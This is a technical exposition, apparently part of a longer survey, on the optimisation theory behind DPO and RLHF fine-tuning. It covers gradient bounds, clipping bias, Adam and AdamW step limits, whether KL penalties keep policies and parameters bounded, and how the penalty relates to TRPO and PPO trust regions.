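If the norm of the gradient never exceeds G, the loss is Lipschitz, so moving θ by a distance d changes the loss by at most Gd. If G also bounds the gradient of every single comparison, the variance of a randomly drawn one is at most G², which satisfies Ghadimi and Lan's assumption of bounded noise. A bound on the average gradient alone isn't enough. For example, the losses θ² and −θ² average to zero everywhere, so the gradient of their average is zero, but drawing one of them at random gives a gradient of 2θ or −2θ, and the variance grows without bound as θ moves away from zero.

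For a convex loss, a gradient bound can replace smoothness. After T steps of size η, the average loss along the run exceeds the loss at any chosen u by at most

‖θ_0 − u‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The second term does not shrink with T, and the loss |θ| shows that a better proof could not remove it. The slope of this loss is −1 for negative θ and 1 for positive θ. Gradient descent from θ = 0.5 with step size 1 alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever, so its loss stays at 0.5, which is exactly ηG²/2. If η is proportional to 1/√T, the whole bound falls like 1/√T.

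If gradients are bounded by G, then θ_T also lies within ηGT of θ_0 after T steps of size η. This bound can be very loose. In the earlier run on one DPO pair, with β = 0.1 and step size 400, the bound on the margin after a thousand steps is 40,000, while the actual margin is 83. If F is smooth, the descent lemma bounds the sum of squared gradient norms, which gives a tighter limit on the total distance of √(2T(F(θ_0) − inf F)/L), or 745 in this example.

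A gradient bound does not imply convergence, since gradient descent on F(θ) = θ moves left at constant speed forever.

Shrinking the steps can force the parameters to converge, but possibly to a point where the gradient isn't zero. If the step sizes have a finite sum and the gradients are bounded, the total distance the parameters move is finite, so θ_t must tend to a point. For example, gradient descent on the two-response loss f, starting from θ = 0 with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, tends to θ = 0.85. There the preferred response has a probability of 70% and the gradient still has size 0.30, so claim 3 (the parameters tend to a point) is true but claims 1 and 2 are false. A training curve that flattens as the learning rate decays to zero may be flattening only because the steps are shrinking.

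### Bounded gradients and strong convexity

On an unbounded parameter space, a loss cannot be strongly convex and have a bounded gradient. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption*, give a short proof. Let F be μ-strongly convex with minimiser θ*. Strong convexity implies 2μ(F(θ) − F(θ*)) ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖², so a gradient bound G gives

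F(θ) − F(θ*) ≤ G²/(2μ).

But strong convexity also implies F(θ) − F(θ*) ≥ (μ/2)‖θ − θ*‖². (The paper prints μ in place of μ/2, which does not affect the argument.) Together, the two inequalities imply that every θ lies within G/μ of θ*, which is impossible if θ ranges over the whole space.

A theorem with both assumptions is therefore implicitly about a bounded region, even if it never mentions one.

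Nguyen and colleagues also show that convergence on strongly convex problems doesn't require the gradient bound. Their bound on the mean squared gradient grows with the excess loss, as Khaled and Richtárik's does, so the noise only has to be finite at θ*. They prove that stochastic gradient descent converges to θ* with probability 1 if each example's loss is convex and L-smooth, and the step sizes are at most 1/(2L) with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. With step sizes of order 1/t, the expected squared distance to θ* falls like 1/t.

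Their example shows that almost every run can converge even when no fixed radius covers every run and no fixed G bounds the gradients that runs meet. Let the losses on the two examples be θ²/2 and θ, so that the average loss is strongly convex with its minimum at −1. A run that starts at θ = 0 and draws the second example t times in a row moves left by the sum of its first t step sizes. This has probability 2^(−t), and the sum can be arbitrarily large.

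Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to log-linear DPO makes the loss strongly convex and its gradient unbounded, but the gradient stays bounded on the region that training visits. Each step of size η multiplies θ − θ_ref by 1 − ηλ and then adds a vector of norm at most 2βη. So if ηλ ≤ 1 and training starts at θ_ref, the parameters stay within 2β/λ of θ_ref, where the norm of the full gradient is at most 4β. This holds for every batch order and for a constant step size. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the radius is 20. Yang, Xu and Lai could use this to prove boundedness for their penalised runs, but they compare these with a clean run that has no penalty, and they would still have to assume boundedness for that run.

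### Gradient clipping

Practitioners often enforce a bound by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c and keeps its direction. (PPO's clipping, which a later section covers, acts on probability ratios instead.) A clipped step moves θ by at most ηc, so T steps move it by at most ηcT.

Clipping the gradient does not change the loss, so it does not make the loss Lipschitz. In the two-weight network at a = 0 and b = 100, one update with step size 1 and the gradient clipped to length 1 still raises the margin from 0 to 100.

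Clipping's effect on convergence depends on whether the gradients are noisy. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) prove in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that with full gradients, clipping only slows training. Clipping preserves the gradient's direction, so the gradient norm eventually falls below the threshold c and clipping stops. For an (L0, L1)-smooth loss with a small enough step size η, the average gradient norm over T steps is of order √(Δ/(ηT)) + Δ/(ηcT), where Δ is the starting excess loss. Clipping adds the second term, which falls faster than the first as T grows.

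When gradients are noisy, clipping can prevent training from reaching a stationary point. Clipping shortens large gradients and leaves small ones unchanged, so the average of the clipped gradients can point in a different direction from the true gradient. Koloskova and colleagues show that if the noise has standard deviation s and the clipping threshold is c, the gradient norm may get stuck at order min(s, s²/c), however small the step size, and that no better general guarantee is possible.

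A DPO example shows how the bias arises. Suppose β = 1, the policy has one parameter, and each step uses one comparison. Nine in ten comparisons have feature difference 1, and the rest have −2. The DPO loss has its minimum at θ = 1.34, where the model gives the winner of a majority comparison a 79% chance of being preferred. Clipping at c = 0.5 shrinks each minority comparison's gradient from nearly 2 to 0.5, which leaves it with about a quarter of its proper weight. The majority's gradients near the solution are too small to be clipped. Training therefore settles around θ = 2.83, where the majority winner's chance is 94%.

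Larger batches reduce the bias, because averaging over a batch reduces s. A true bound on single-comparison gradients can remove it. In log-linear DPO with β = 0.1, no gradient exceeds 0.2, so a threshold of 1 never clips anything. A neural network has no such guarantee in advance. In a logistic regression experiment at batch size 1, Koloskova and colleagues found that smaller step sizes lowered the final gradient norm only when gradients were not clipped.

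### How far Adam can move the parameters

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, has a built-in limit on its steps. For each coordinate it keeps a running average of the gradient, with decay rate ρ_1, and another of the squared gradient, with decay rate ρ_2. The step is η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A very large gradient raises both, so it cannot produce a very large step. By Cauchy-Schwarz, as *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) shows, one step moves a coordinate by at most

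η(1 − ρ_1)/(√(1 − ρ_2) · √(1 − ρ_1²/ρ_2)).

At the common settings ρ_1 = 0.9 and ρ_2 = 0.999, this bound is 7.3η for any sequence of gradients. The argument requires ρ_1² < ρ_2. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) derives a similar condition from a continuous-time model of Adam and suggests that updates may grow exponentially when that condition fails.

Over many steps, the average movement is usually smaller than this worst case. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, bound the average update for any gradients when ρ_1 ≤ ρ_2. If the learning rate η is constant and the logarithm of the running average of squared gradients stays within a fixed range, their bound approaches η per step as the run gets longer.

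In a fine-tuning run of 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate η of 5 × 10^(−7), a coordinate moving by η per step can move 0.001 in total. If all the coordinates of a model with 7 billion parameters moved that far, the parameter vector would move by 0.001 × √(7 × 10^9), or about 84. With the worst-case factor of 7.3, a coordinate can move by 0.0073 and the vector by about 610.

One can compute such a radius before training, but it helps little in a proof that relies on curvature, because the curvature factor can be tiny at that radius. For a log-linear policy with β = 0.1 and feature differences of norm 2, the factor can be as small as 5 × 10^(−8) at a radius of 84. The radius also grows in proportion to T, so it cannot give a single bound that holds for all T. A later section compares the radius with measured weight changes.

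Recent convergence proofs for Adam bound the size of each step and don't need a compact parameter set. *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (2026) uses a smoothness condition with constants H_0 and H_1, whose estimates grow with the loss F(θ), like H_0 + H_1F(θ). These estimates apply only to steps that move no coordinate by more than 1/√H_1. The paper's slightly looser bound on an Adam step is 10η per coordinate, so a learning rate η below 1/(10√H_1) keeps steps within that limit, without requiring a bound on the loss's gradient. *High Probability Convergence of Adam Under Unbounded Gradients and Affine Variance Noise* (2023) also drops the bounded-gradient assumption and lets the noise grow with the gradient.

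### Weight decay in AdamW

AdamW, a common variant, also multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the weight decay. As with the quadratic penalty above, this shrinkage keeps the parameters bounded when the updates are bounded. If the parameters converge to θ_∞, the average update must cancel the shrinkage, so in units of η it has size λ|θ_∞| in each coordinate. By Xie and Li's bound, that size is at most 1 in the limit, so no coordinate of θ_∞ can exceed 1/λ in absolute value.

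Their theorem covers full-batch AdamW with ρ_1 ≤ ρ_2 and non-increasing learning rates whose sum is infinite. It assumes, but does not prove, that the parameters converge. Any limit then satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to |θ_j| ≤ 1/λ for every coordinate j. A coordinate with a non-zero gradient must be at 1/λ or −1/λ, on the side towards which gradient descent pushes it. If the loss is convex, the limit minimises it under this constraint. In the two-response instance, AdamW with λ = 0.1 can therefore converge only to θ = 10, where the preferred response has a probability of 99.995%.

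Weight decay thus acts as an implicit compact constraint. The constraint is centred on the origin, so it does not keep the policy near π_ref. It also takes a long time to have much effect in fine-tuning. The influence of the starting point decays as (1 − ηλ)^T, on a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 5 × 10^(−7), that is 20 million steps for λ = 0.1 and 200 million for λ = 0.01. Over a run of 2,000 steps, weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the parameters by 0.01%.

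Xie and Li could observe the constraint because they used much larger values of ηλ. They trained a two-layer transformer with full batches for 12,800 steps at a learning rate of about 0.003, with λ = 1 or 2, so the timescale was only about 160 to 320 steps. The largest coordinate stayed within 1/λ when the two decay rates were equal, and also at ρ_1 = 0.9 and ρ_2 = 0.95. It exceeded 1/λ at the default ρ_2 = 0.999, because ηλ was larger than 1 − ρ_2. Xie and Li expect the parameters to stay well inside the limit when small batches make the gradients very noisy, because noise enlarges the denominator of Adam's update and so makes the average update smaller.

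## Does the KL penalty in RLHF keep the policy and its parameters bounded?

In the policy stage of RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy within a bounded ratio of the reference policy. The penalty alone doesn't keep the parameters bounded, because reverse KL levels off as they go to infinity. The parameters can still stay bounded during training, but the proof has to use the direction of the gradient as well as the size of the penalty.

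### The optimal policy

Suppose a prompt has K possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a positive probability. A policy is then a list of K non-negative numbers that sum to one. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, so the policy space is compact even if θ is unrestricted. The objective J is continuous on this space, so it has a maximum.

We can also bound how far the maximiser π* is from π_ref. The closed form gives log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then log Z(x) lies between r_min/β and r_max/β, so

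|log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| ≤ (r_max − r_min)/β.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, π* changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. If the policy has one logit per response, the policy stage has a finite solution, because the logits of π* are log π_ref + r/β, up to a common constant. DPO has no finite solution when the labels are separable.

Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-reward response (assuming there are no ties). A softmax can only approach this policy as its logits diverge. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that gradient ascent with one logit per response still drives the average reward to its maximum. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a single prompt with rewards between 0 and 1, exact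 gradients and step size 2/5, the average reward after t steps is within 1/(c²t) of its maximum, where c is the smallest probability the best response has during the run. It also proves that no rate faster than order 1/t is possible in general.

The constant in the bound can be very large. If the initial policy assigns the best response a probability of one in a million, c is at most 10^(−6) and the bound is at least 10^12/t.

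### Reverse KL levels off

Take the two-response example again, with features 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy, a reward of 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, and β = 0.1. Write p = σ(θ) for the probability of the first response. Then

J(θ) = p − 0.1 · [log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

The term in brackets is the reverse KL, which never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. J tends to 0.9307 as θ → ∞ and to −0.0693 as θ → −∞, whereas a coercive penalty would send J to minus infinity in both limits.

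The maximum is at θ = 10, where J exceeds its limit at infinity by only 4.5 × 10^(−6). The gradient is

J′(θ) = p(1 − p)(1 − 0.1θ),

which has the right sign on both sides of 10 but almost vanishes far away. At θ = 20 it is −2 × 10^(−9), so gradient ascent with step size 1 would need more than 300 million steps to get back to 19.

At θ = −20 the gradient is also tiny, at 6 × 10^(−9), but J is 1.0 below its maximum, which is almost its entire range.

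The same thing happens with any finite set of responses. If the policy moves all its probability to one response y, the reverse KL is log(1/π_ref(y)), which can be large for a long text. At β = 0.1, a reference probability of e^(−100) makes the penalty 10. But the penalty is still finite, and increasing the logits further adds almost nothing to it.

The penalty for removing a response is far smaller. A policy that drops y and rescales the other reference probabilities has a reverse KL of −log(1 − π_ref(y)). If π_ref(y) is 0.1%, the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.0001, even though the logit of y has gone to minus infinity. Starting from π_ref, removing a response raises J if its reward is below average by more than a threshold slightly above β. The set of parameters with J at or above its starting value is then unbounded, so the sublevel-set argument used for coercive losses doesn't bound the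 parameters.

Reverse KL can be coercive when there is a continuum of responses. Suppose a response is a number y between 0 and 1, the reference distribution is uniform, and the policy has density proportional to e^(θy). For large θ, the reverse KL is about log θ − 1, which grows without limit as θ increases. If we replace the interval with 1,000 equally likely points, the KL cannot exceed log 1,000, or about 6.9.

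Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, give conditions on the features under which reverse KL grows without limit as the parameters grow. Trigonometric features satisfy these conditions, but hat functions (piecewise-linear bumps) are a counterexample. When the conditions hold and rewards are bounded, an ascent method that never lowers the objective keeps the parameters in a compact set. They use this to prove that the objective converges at a linear rate, for exact gradients in continuous time and features that can represent the regularised value function. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so boundedness can't be proved this way.

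### Forward KL as a barrier

The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), behaves differently. It contains −log π_θ(y) for every response y, weighted by the fixed probability π_ref(y), so it goes to infinity if any π_θ(y) goes to zero. In the two-response example it grows like |θ|/2, reaching 4.3 at θ = 10 and 9.3 at θ = 20.

For a log-linear policy, moving along a direction u eventually increases the forward KL at the rate

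max over y of ⟨u, ψ(x, y)⟩ − average of ⟨u, ψ(x, y)⟩ under π_ref.

This is positive unless u gives every response to the prompt the same score, in which case moving along u doesn't change the policy. If rewards are bounded, a forward KL penalty therefore makes the negative of the objective coercive in every direction that changes the policy.

If the example uses the forward KL instead of the reverse KL, with the weight still at 0.1, the optimum moves from θ = 10 to θ = 3.0, and the probability of the better response falls from 99.995% to 95.2%. The table shows θ during gradient ascent from 0 with step size 1.

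| Steps | No penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

For the first thousand steps, the reverse KL makes little difference. The run with forward KL has already converged by then.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* uses the forward KL from a uniform policy as a "log barrier". For a single prompt with K responses and a penalty weight λ, it proves that the average reward is within 2λ of the maximum wherever the gradient norm is at most λ/(2K). At such a point, any response with an above-average reward has a probability of at least 1/(2K), so the policy gradient for that response can be small only if its advantage over the average is also small. Reverse KL gives no such guarantee. With the forward penalty, the gradient at θ = −20 in the example is 0.05, which would quickly move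 the policy away.

According to the paper, the entropy regulariser more common in practice is far less aggressive, since it always lies between 0 and log K. It corresponds to a reverse KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, because that KL equals log K minus the entropy. For any other reference policy, J is the entropy-regularised objective with reward r + β log π_ref.

The paper left open whether the entropy regulariser allows a polynomial rate. Mei and colleagues show that the regulariser gives a linear rate with one logit per response and exact gradients. The rate constant depends on how small the probabilities become. In the two-response example, each step eventually shrinks the distance to θ = 10 by a fraction 4.5 × 10^(−6) of its current value, so reducing it tenfold takes about 500,000 steps.

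Chen and colleagues explain why this analysis does not need coercivity. For each prompt, the gradient's entries always sum to zero, so the sum of the logits stays fixed. The proof then shows that no response's probability approaches zero during the run. Together, these facts keep every logit bounded.

### A gradient that points to the optimum

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove boundedness for log-linear policies. They write the policy relative to the reference,

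π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩),

so θ = 0 is the reference policy. They also assume that the reward is linear in the same features, r = ⟨w, ψ⟩. By the closed form, the policy with parameters θ* = w/β is optimal.

By the covariance formulas in the previous section, the gradient of J is the covariance, under the current policy, between the features and the penalised reward r − β log(π_θ/π_ref). For this policy class, the penalised reward is ⟨w − βθ, ψ⟩ plus a term that doesn't depend on the response. The gradient is therefore

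∇J(θ) = β · V(θ)(θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features, averaged over prompts. Li and colleagues set β = 1 by rescaling the reward, which gives V(θ)(θ* − θ). In the two-response example, V(θ) is p(1 − p) and θ* is 10.

One step of gradient ascent with step size η gives

θ_(t+1) − θ* = (I − ηβV(θ_t))(θ_t − θ*).

If the features have norm at most 1, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix lie between 0 and 1. So for any η up to 2/β, the distance to θ* never increases. If θ* and the starting point both have norm at most D, this distance is at most 2D, and every iterate has norm at most 3D. If the run starts at the reference policy, every iterate has norm at most 2D.

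The argument uses only the form of the KL penalty's gradient, not the penalty's value. Bounding the iterates also lets us prove convergence. In any direction that affects the policy on the training prompts, the features have positive variance at every θ. Because the closed ball of radius 3D is compact, this variance has a positive minimum on it. The distance to θ* in those directions therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step (for η ≤ 1/β), so the parameters tend to a point, as claim 3 states. The constant can be as poor as in the two-response example. Li and colleagues instead bound the gradient and derive an optimisation error of order T^(−1/4) after T steps, plus a term that shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

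### The premises

Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available during training. The same algebra works for a learned reward ⟨w, ψ⟩, but D must then be at least ‖w‖/β, which is 10 when ‖w‖ = 1 and β = 0.1. A reward model fitted to separable comparisons has no finite solution, so ‖w‖ grows as long as training continues. A fixed radius for the policy stage therefore requires a bound on ‖w‖, whether from a penalty, clipping or early stopping.

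The policy and the reward must also use the same features. Suppose three responses have features −1, 0 and 1, rewards 1, 0 and 0.7, and reference probabilities 10%, 25% and 65%. The reward isn't linear in the feature, because the middle response has the lowest reward. At β = 0.1, gradient ascent from the reference policy with a small step size moves towards the third response and converges near θ = 7, where J = 0.66. But θ near −10 favours the first response and gives J = 0.77. The parameters remain bounded, but claim 2 (J tends to its supremum) fails. Li and colleagues prove that every stationary point is a global maximum when the policy and the reward use the same features.

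The step size matters too. In the two-response example, a single step of size 1,000 from θ = 0 moves θ to 250, where the gradient is too small for training to bring it back. J is only 4.5 × 10^(−6) below its maximum there, so a plot of the objective would not show the problem.

### Noise from sampled responses

Li and colleagues also analyse a stochastic version that picks a random prompt at each step and computes the exact average over that prompt's responses. Each prompt's gradient has the same form but uses its own covariance matrix, so the distance to θ* still cannot increase.

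In practice, training also samples the responses. Let R_y = r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) be the penalised reward of a response y sampled from the policy. A simple unbiased estimate of the gradient is R_y times the difference between the features of y and the policy's average features.

The argument fails with this estimate. In the two-response example, the exact gradient points back towards 10 when θ is above 10. But sampling the better response gives an estimate of about +0.93(1 − p), which moves θ further away. Sampling the worse response gives an estimate of about −0.1(θ − 0.7), which moves θ back by much more, but the probability of sampling it is only about e^(−θ).

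If a run samples only the better response, θ grows without bound, roughly like log t. Any finite sequence of better responses has positive probability, so no fixed radius contains θ in every run. With step size 2, the expected wait for the next worse response is infinite, because the probability of sampling one keeps falling during the wait. This drift does little harm, since J is within 4.5 × 10^(−6) of its maximum at any θ above 10.

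A common way of reducing noise restores the bound. Sample several responses to the same prompt, and subtract the group's average penalised reward from each R_y before averaging the estimates. The differences sum to zero within the group, so we may replace the policy's average features with the group's own average. For matched linear features, each difference is also β⟨θ* − θ, ψ_y − ψ̄⟩, where ψ̄ is the group average. The estimate is therefore exactly

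β · V̂ · (θ* − θ),

where V̂ is the covariance matrix of the features within the sampled group. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues either, and none above 1. However unlucky the sample, the update cannot increase the distance to θ* when η ≤ 2/β, and every run stays within 3D. A group of identical responses simply gives no update. The expected estimate is slightly smaller than the true gradient, by a factor of 1 − 1/n for groups of n, but it has the same direction.

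### A small KL with large parameters

For a neural network, θ* − θ no longer appears in the gradient, so this proof doesn't apply. A bound on the KL doesn't bound the parameters either, because a network can represent the same policy with arbitrarily large parameters.

The KL penalty does not keep the parameters bounded, partly because of the softmax. Adding the same vector to every row of the matrix that computes token logits shifts all the logits at a position equally, so the probabilities don't change. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the added vector has length 1, the matrix moves by √50,000, or about 224, in Frobenius norm, while the KL stays at zero.

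Rescaling can also make weights much larger without changing the policy. In a network with ReLU activations and no biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's by 1,000 gives the same outputs. In the two-weight network, where θ is the product ab, the weights (1, 1) and (1,000, 0.001) give the same policy. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning with less memory and compute, freezes each original weight matrix and trains a correction that is the product BA of two thin matrices. Replacing B with cB and A with A/c leaves the correction unchanged for any c other than 0. If B is zero, as it usually is at the start of training, A can be anything without affecting the correction.

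These examples show that no KL limit can imply a parameter limit, but they don't show that training follows such directions. For the two-weight network, plain gradient steps don't. Let g be the derivative of the objective, or a noisy estimate of it, with respect to the product ab. A step changes a by ηgb and b by ηga, and expanding the squares gives

a_(t+1)² − b_(t+1)² = (1 − η²g²)(a_t² − b_t²).

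As long as ηg stays between −√2 and √2, the imbalance between the two weights, |a² − b²|, never grows. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², both weights stay bounded if their product does. With equal starting weights and a product no larger than 10, a² + b² never exceeds 20. The starting point and update rule limit the imbalance, and the KL penalty plays no part in this. Adam scales the updates to a and b separately, so this limit on the imbalance doesn't carry over to it.

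Even for a log-linear policy, where different parameters usually give different policies, a parameter can grow very large while the KL stays small. For example, if a response has a reference probability of one in a million, sending its logit to minus infinity gives a reverse KL of only about one millionth.

### From parameter distance to KL

For log-linear policies, a bound does hold in the other direction. It is the one that Yang, Xu and Lai apply to their clean and label-flipped runs:

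KL(π_θ‖π_θ′) ≤ ½‖θ − θ′‖² if the features have norm at most 1.

To derive it, let A(θ) be the logarithm of the policy's normalising sum. Its gradient is the average feature vector and its Hessian is the covariance matrix V(θ). Writing out the KL gives

KL(π_θ‖π_θ′) = A(θ′) − A(θ) − ⟨∇A(θ), θ′ − θ⟩,

which is the error in a linear approximation to A. By Taylor's theorem, this error equals ½(θ′ − θ)ᵀV(θ′ − θ), with V evaluated somewhere between the two parameters. The eigenvalues of V are at most 1, which gives the result.

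The bound is informative when the distance is small. If two parameter vectors are 0.1 apart, the KL is at most 0.005. At a distance of 10 the bound is 50, but in the two-response example the KL from the uniform policy never exceeds 0.69.

A neural network has no such bound with a fixed constant. In the two-weight network, the policy is uniform at a = 0 and b = 100. Increasing a by 0.1 raises the product ab from 0 to 10 and the KL from the uniform policy from 0 to 0.69.

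## In what sense is the KL penalty a trust region?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the KL term "the trust region of RLHF". The phrase comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning, where a trust region limits how far the policy may move in a single update. The RLHF penalty instead penalises the policy's total distance from a fixed reference policy. This does imply a limit on that distance, but the limit is loose at common values of β.

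### A limit on each update

In reinforcement learning, a policy picks an action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. An action's *advantage* is how much more reward it leads to, on average, than an action sampled from the policy in that state.

A new policy reaches different states from the old one, but the data come from the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore use a local estimate L(π), which scores the new policy's choices in the states that the old policy visited. At π_old, L has the same value and gradient as the true expected reward η. Further away it can be wrong, but only by a limited amount:

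η(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max over states of KL(π_old‖π), with C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)².

Here A is the largest absolute advantage, and γ < 1 is the factor that discounts later rewards.

Let α be the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the two policies in any state. L ignores how the new policy changes which states it reaches, which is an effect of order α. That change matters only if the new policy's choices have a non-zero average advantage, which is also of order α. The error is therefore of order α², and Pinsker's inequality, α² ≤ KL/2, bounds it in terms of the KL. The inequality holds with the two policies in either order, so the guarantee holds for either direction of the KL, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

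The right-hand side of the bound equals η(π_old) when π = π_old, so any policy that raises it above that value also raises the true expected reward. But with A = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, and a KL of 0.0001 lowers the bound by about 4 units of reward. Schulman and colleagues note that this penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises L subject to KL ≤ δ. It limits the average KL over states, not the maximum, and they call this a heuristic. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved bounds for the average version. Under the constraint, an update can lower the expected reward, but by no more than an amount that depends on δ.

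TRPO limits the size of each update but not the total distance the policy moves. In the two-response example, ten updates with a KL of 0.01 each can raise the probability of the better response from 50% to 99.1%, and two more can raise it past 99.9999%. The RLHF penalty is centred on a fixed policy, π_ref, and sets no limit on any single update.

There is one exact connection between the two. PPO, the usual algorithm for the policy stage, typically computes the penalised rewards once, when it samples the responses, and then takes several gradient steps. During those steps the reward is R_old = r − β log(π_old/π_ref). Splitting log(π/π_ref) into log(π/π_old) + log(π_old/π_ref) gives

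J(π) = average of R_old under π − β · KL(π‖π_old).

So the true objective contains a penalty, weighted by β, on the distance from the previous policy, and the fixed rewards omit this penalty. The penalty's gradient is zero at π_old, so omitting it matters only after the first step.

### The region that the penalty implies

Suppose training ends at a policy π with J(π) ≥ J(π_ref). The KL of π_ref from itself is zero, so the average reward of π minus β · KL(π‖π_ref) is at least the average reward of π_ref. Rearranging,

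KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (gain in average reward)/β.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1, and at β = 0.05 the KL is at most 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). This bound defines a region of policies. Their parameters can still be unbounded, because reverse KL isn't generally coercive in the parameters.

A policy can come very close to this limit. Suppose one response has reward 1 and reference probability e^(−20), and all others have reward 0. A policy that always gives this response has a KL of 20, and its J is only two billionths below J(π_ref). The optimal policy π* stays further below the limit, because J(π*) exceeds J(π_ref) by β · KL(π_ref‖π*). The sum KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) therefore equals π*'s gain in expected reward over π_ref, divided by β.

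Real rewards often have no fixed range. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, scaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the initial policy's responses, and used β = 0.03 for one summarisation task. With that β, a gain of three standard deviations would allow a KL divergence of up to 100 nats. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used β = 0.02 for most runs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that human ratings were best with KL coefficients around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. At 0.02, each extra unit of reward allows up to 50 more nats.

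The argument also needs J not to have fallen below its starting value. The descent lemma guarantees this for an L-smooth J under exact gradient ascent with a step size η of at most 1/L. With noisy gradients of variance s², the expected J can fall by up to Lη²s²/2 per step. After T steps, the bound on the expected KL becomes (expected gain + TLη²s²/2)/β, which grows with T when the step size is constant. A developer can check after training whether J has fallen by estimating the reward and the KL from the trained policy's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, a KL of 30 would mean that J had fallen.

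### What 20 nats allows

Total variation limits how much the policy's behaviour can change. If it is 0.07, no kind of response can become more than 7 percentage points more or less likely. With a KL of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation of at most √0.005, or about 0.07. With a KL of 20 nats, the bound is √10, or about 3.2. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the inequality is uninformative for any KL of 2 nats or more. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), is tighter at large KL, but at 20 nats it still allows a total variation within about a billionth of 1.

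The limit of 20 nats is also an average over prompts. Suppose a policy raises the average reward by 0.5 at an average KL of 2 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.1, so J is 0.4 above its starting value. With the same average reward, the average KL could rise by another 8 nats before J fell below its starting value. If that whole increase came from prompts that make up 1% of the data, the KL on those prompts would rise by an average of 800 nats, which is possible for long responses. The condition J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) alone does not rule this out, but the optimal policy can't do it, because the bound on its log-ratios from the previous section holds for each prompt separately.

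### From a price to a limit

To impose a limit directly, one can maximise the average reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ δ. Lagrange's method moves the constraint into the objective:

average reward − β · (KL(π‖π_ref) − δ).

For a fixed β, the term βδ is constant, so the maximiser is π*. Over all distributions, the average reward is linear in the policy and the KL is convex, so if the KL limit binds, the solution is the π* whose β makes its KL equal to δ.

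The right β depends on the rewards. In the two-response example with a reward gap of 1, β = 1 gives a KL of 0.11. If all rewards double and β stays at 1, the KL rises to 0.33, and β must also double to keep the same policy. A KL limit of 0.11 selects that policy in both cases. For a neural policy, the penalty and the limit may not be equivalent, because the achievable combinations of reward and KL need not form a convex set. Some solutions to the constrained problem may then not maximise the penalised objective for any β.

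Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a practical reason for TRPO's choice of a constraint, namely that a single β rarely works well across problems, or even throughout one run. Ziegler and colleagues had similar trouble with the distance from the fixed reference policy. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β after each update:

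β ← β · (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the KL is above the target, β rises, which strengthens the penalty. The targets were 6 and 10 nats for two tasks with 24-token outputs. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates, during which the KL can stay above the target. The runs had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 updates, which leaves time to correct this, but the rule sets no hard limit on the KL.

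Changing β during a run also changes the objective J. A convergence theorem for fixed β covers such a run only if β settles. The implicit radius above also no longer follows from comparing the first and last values of J, because those values come from different objectives.

A policy can also reach a KL target without being optimal for that KL. On a task with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with an estimate of the best reward possible at each KL. After two million training samples, their policies still fell significantly short of that estimate, though longer training largely closed the gap.

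### PPO removes an incentive

PPO replaces TRPO's constraint with a simpler device. Let w be the probability of a sampled token under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, and let Â be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(w · Â, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â),

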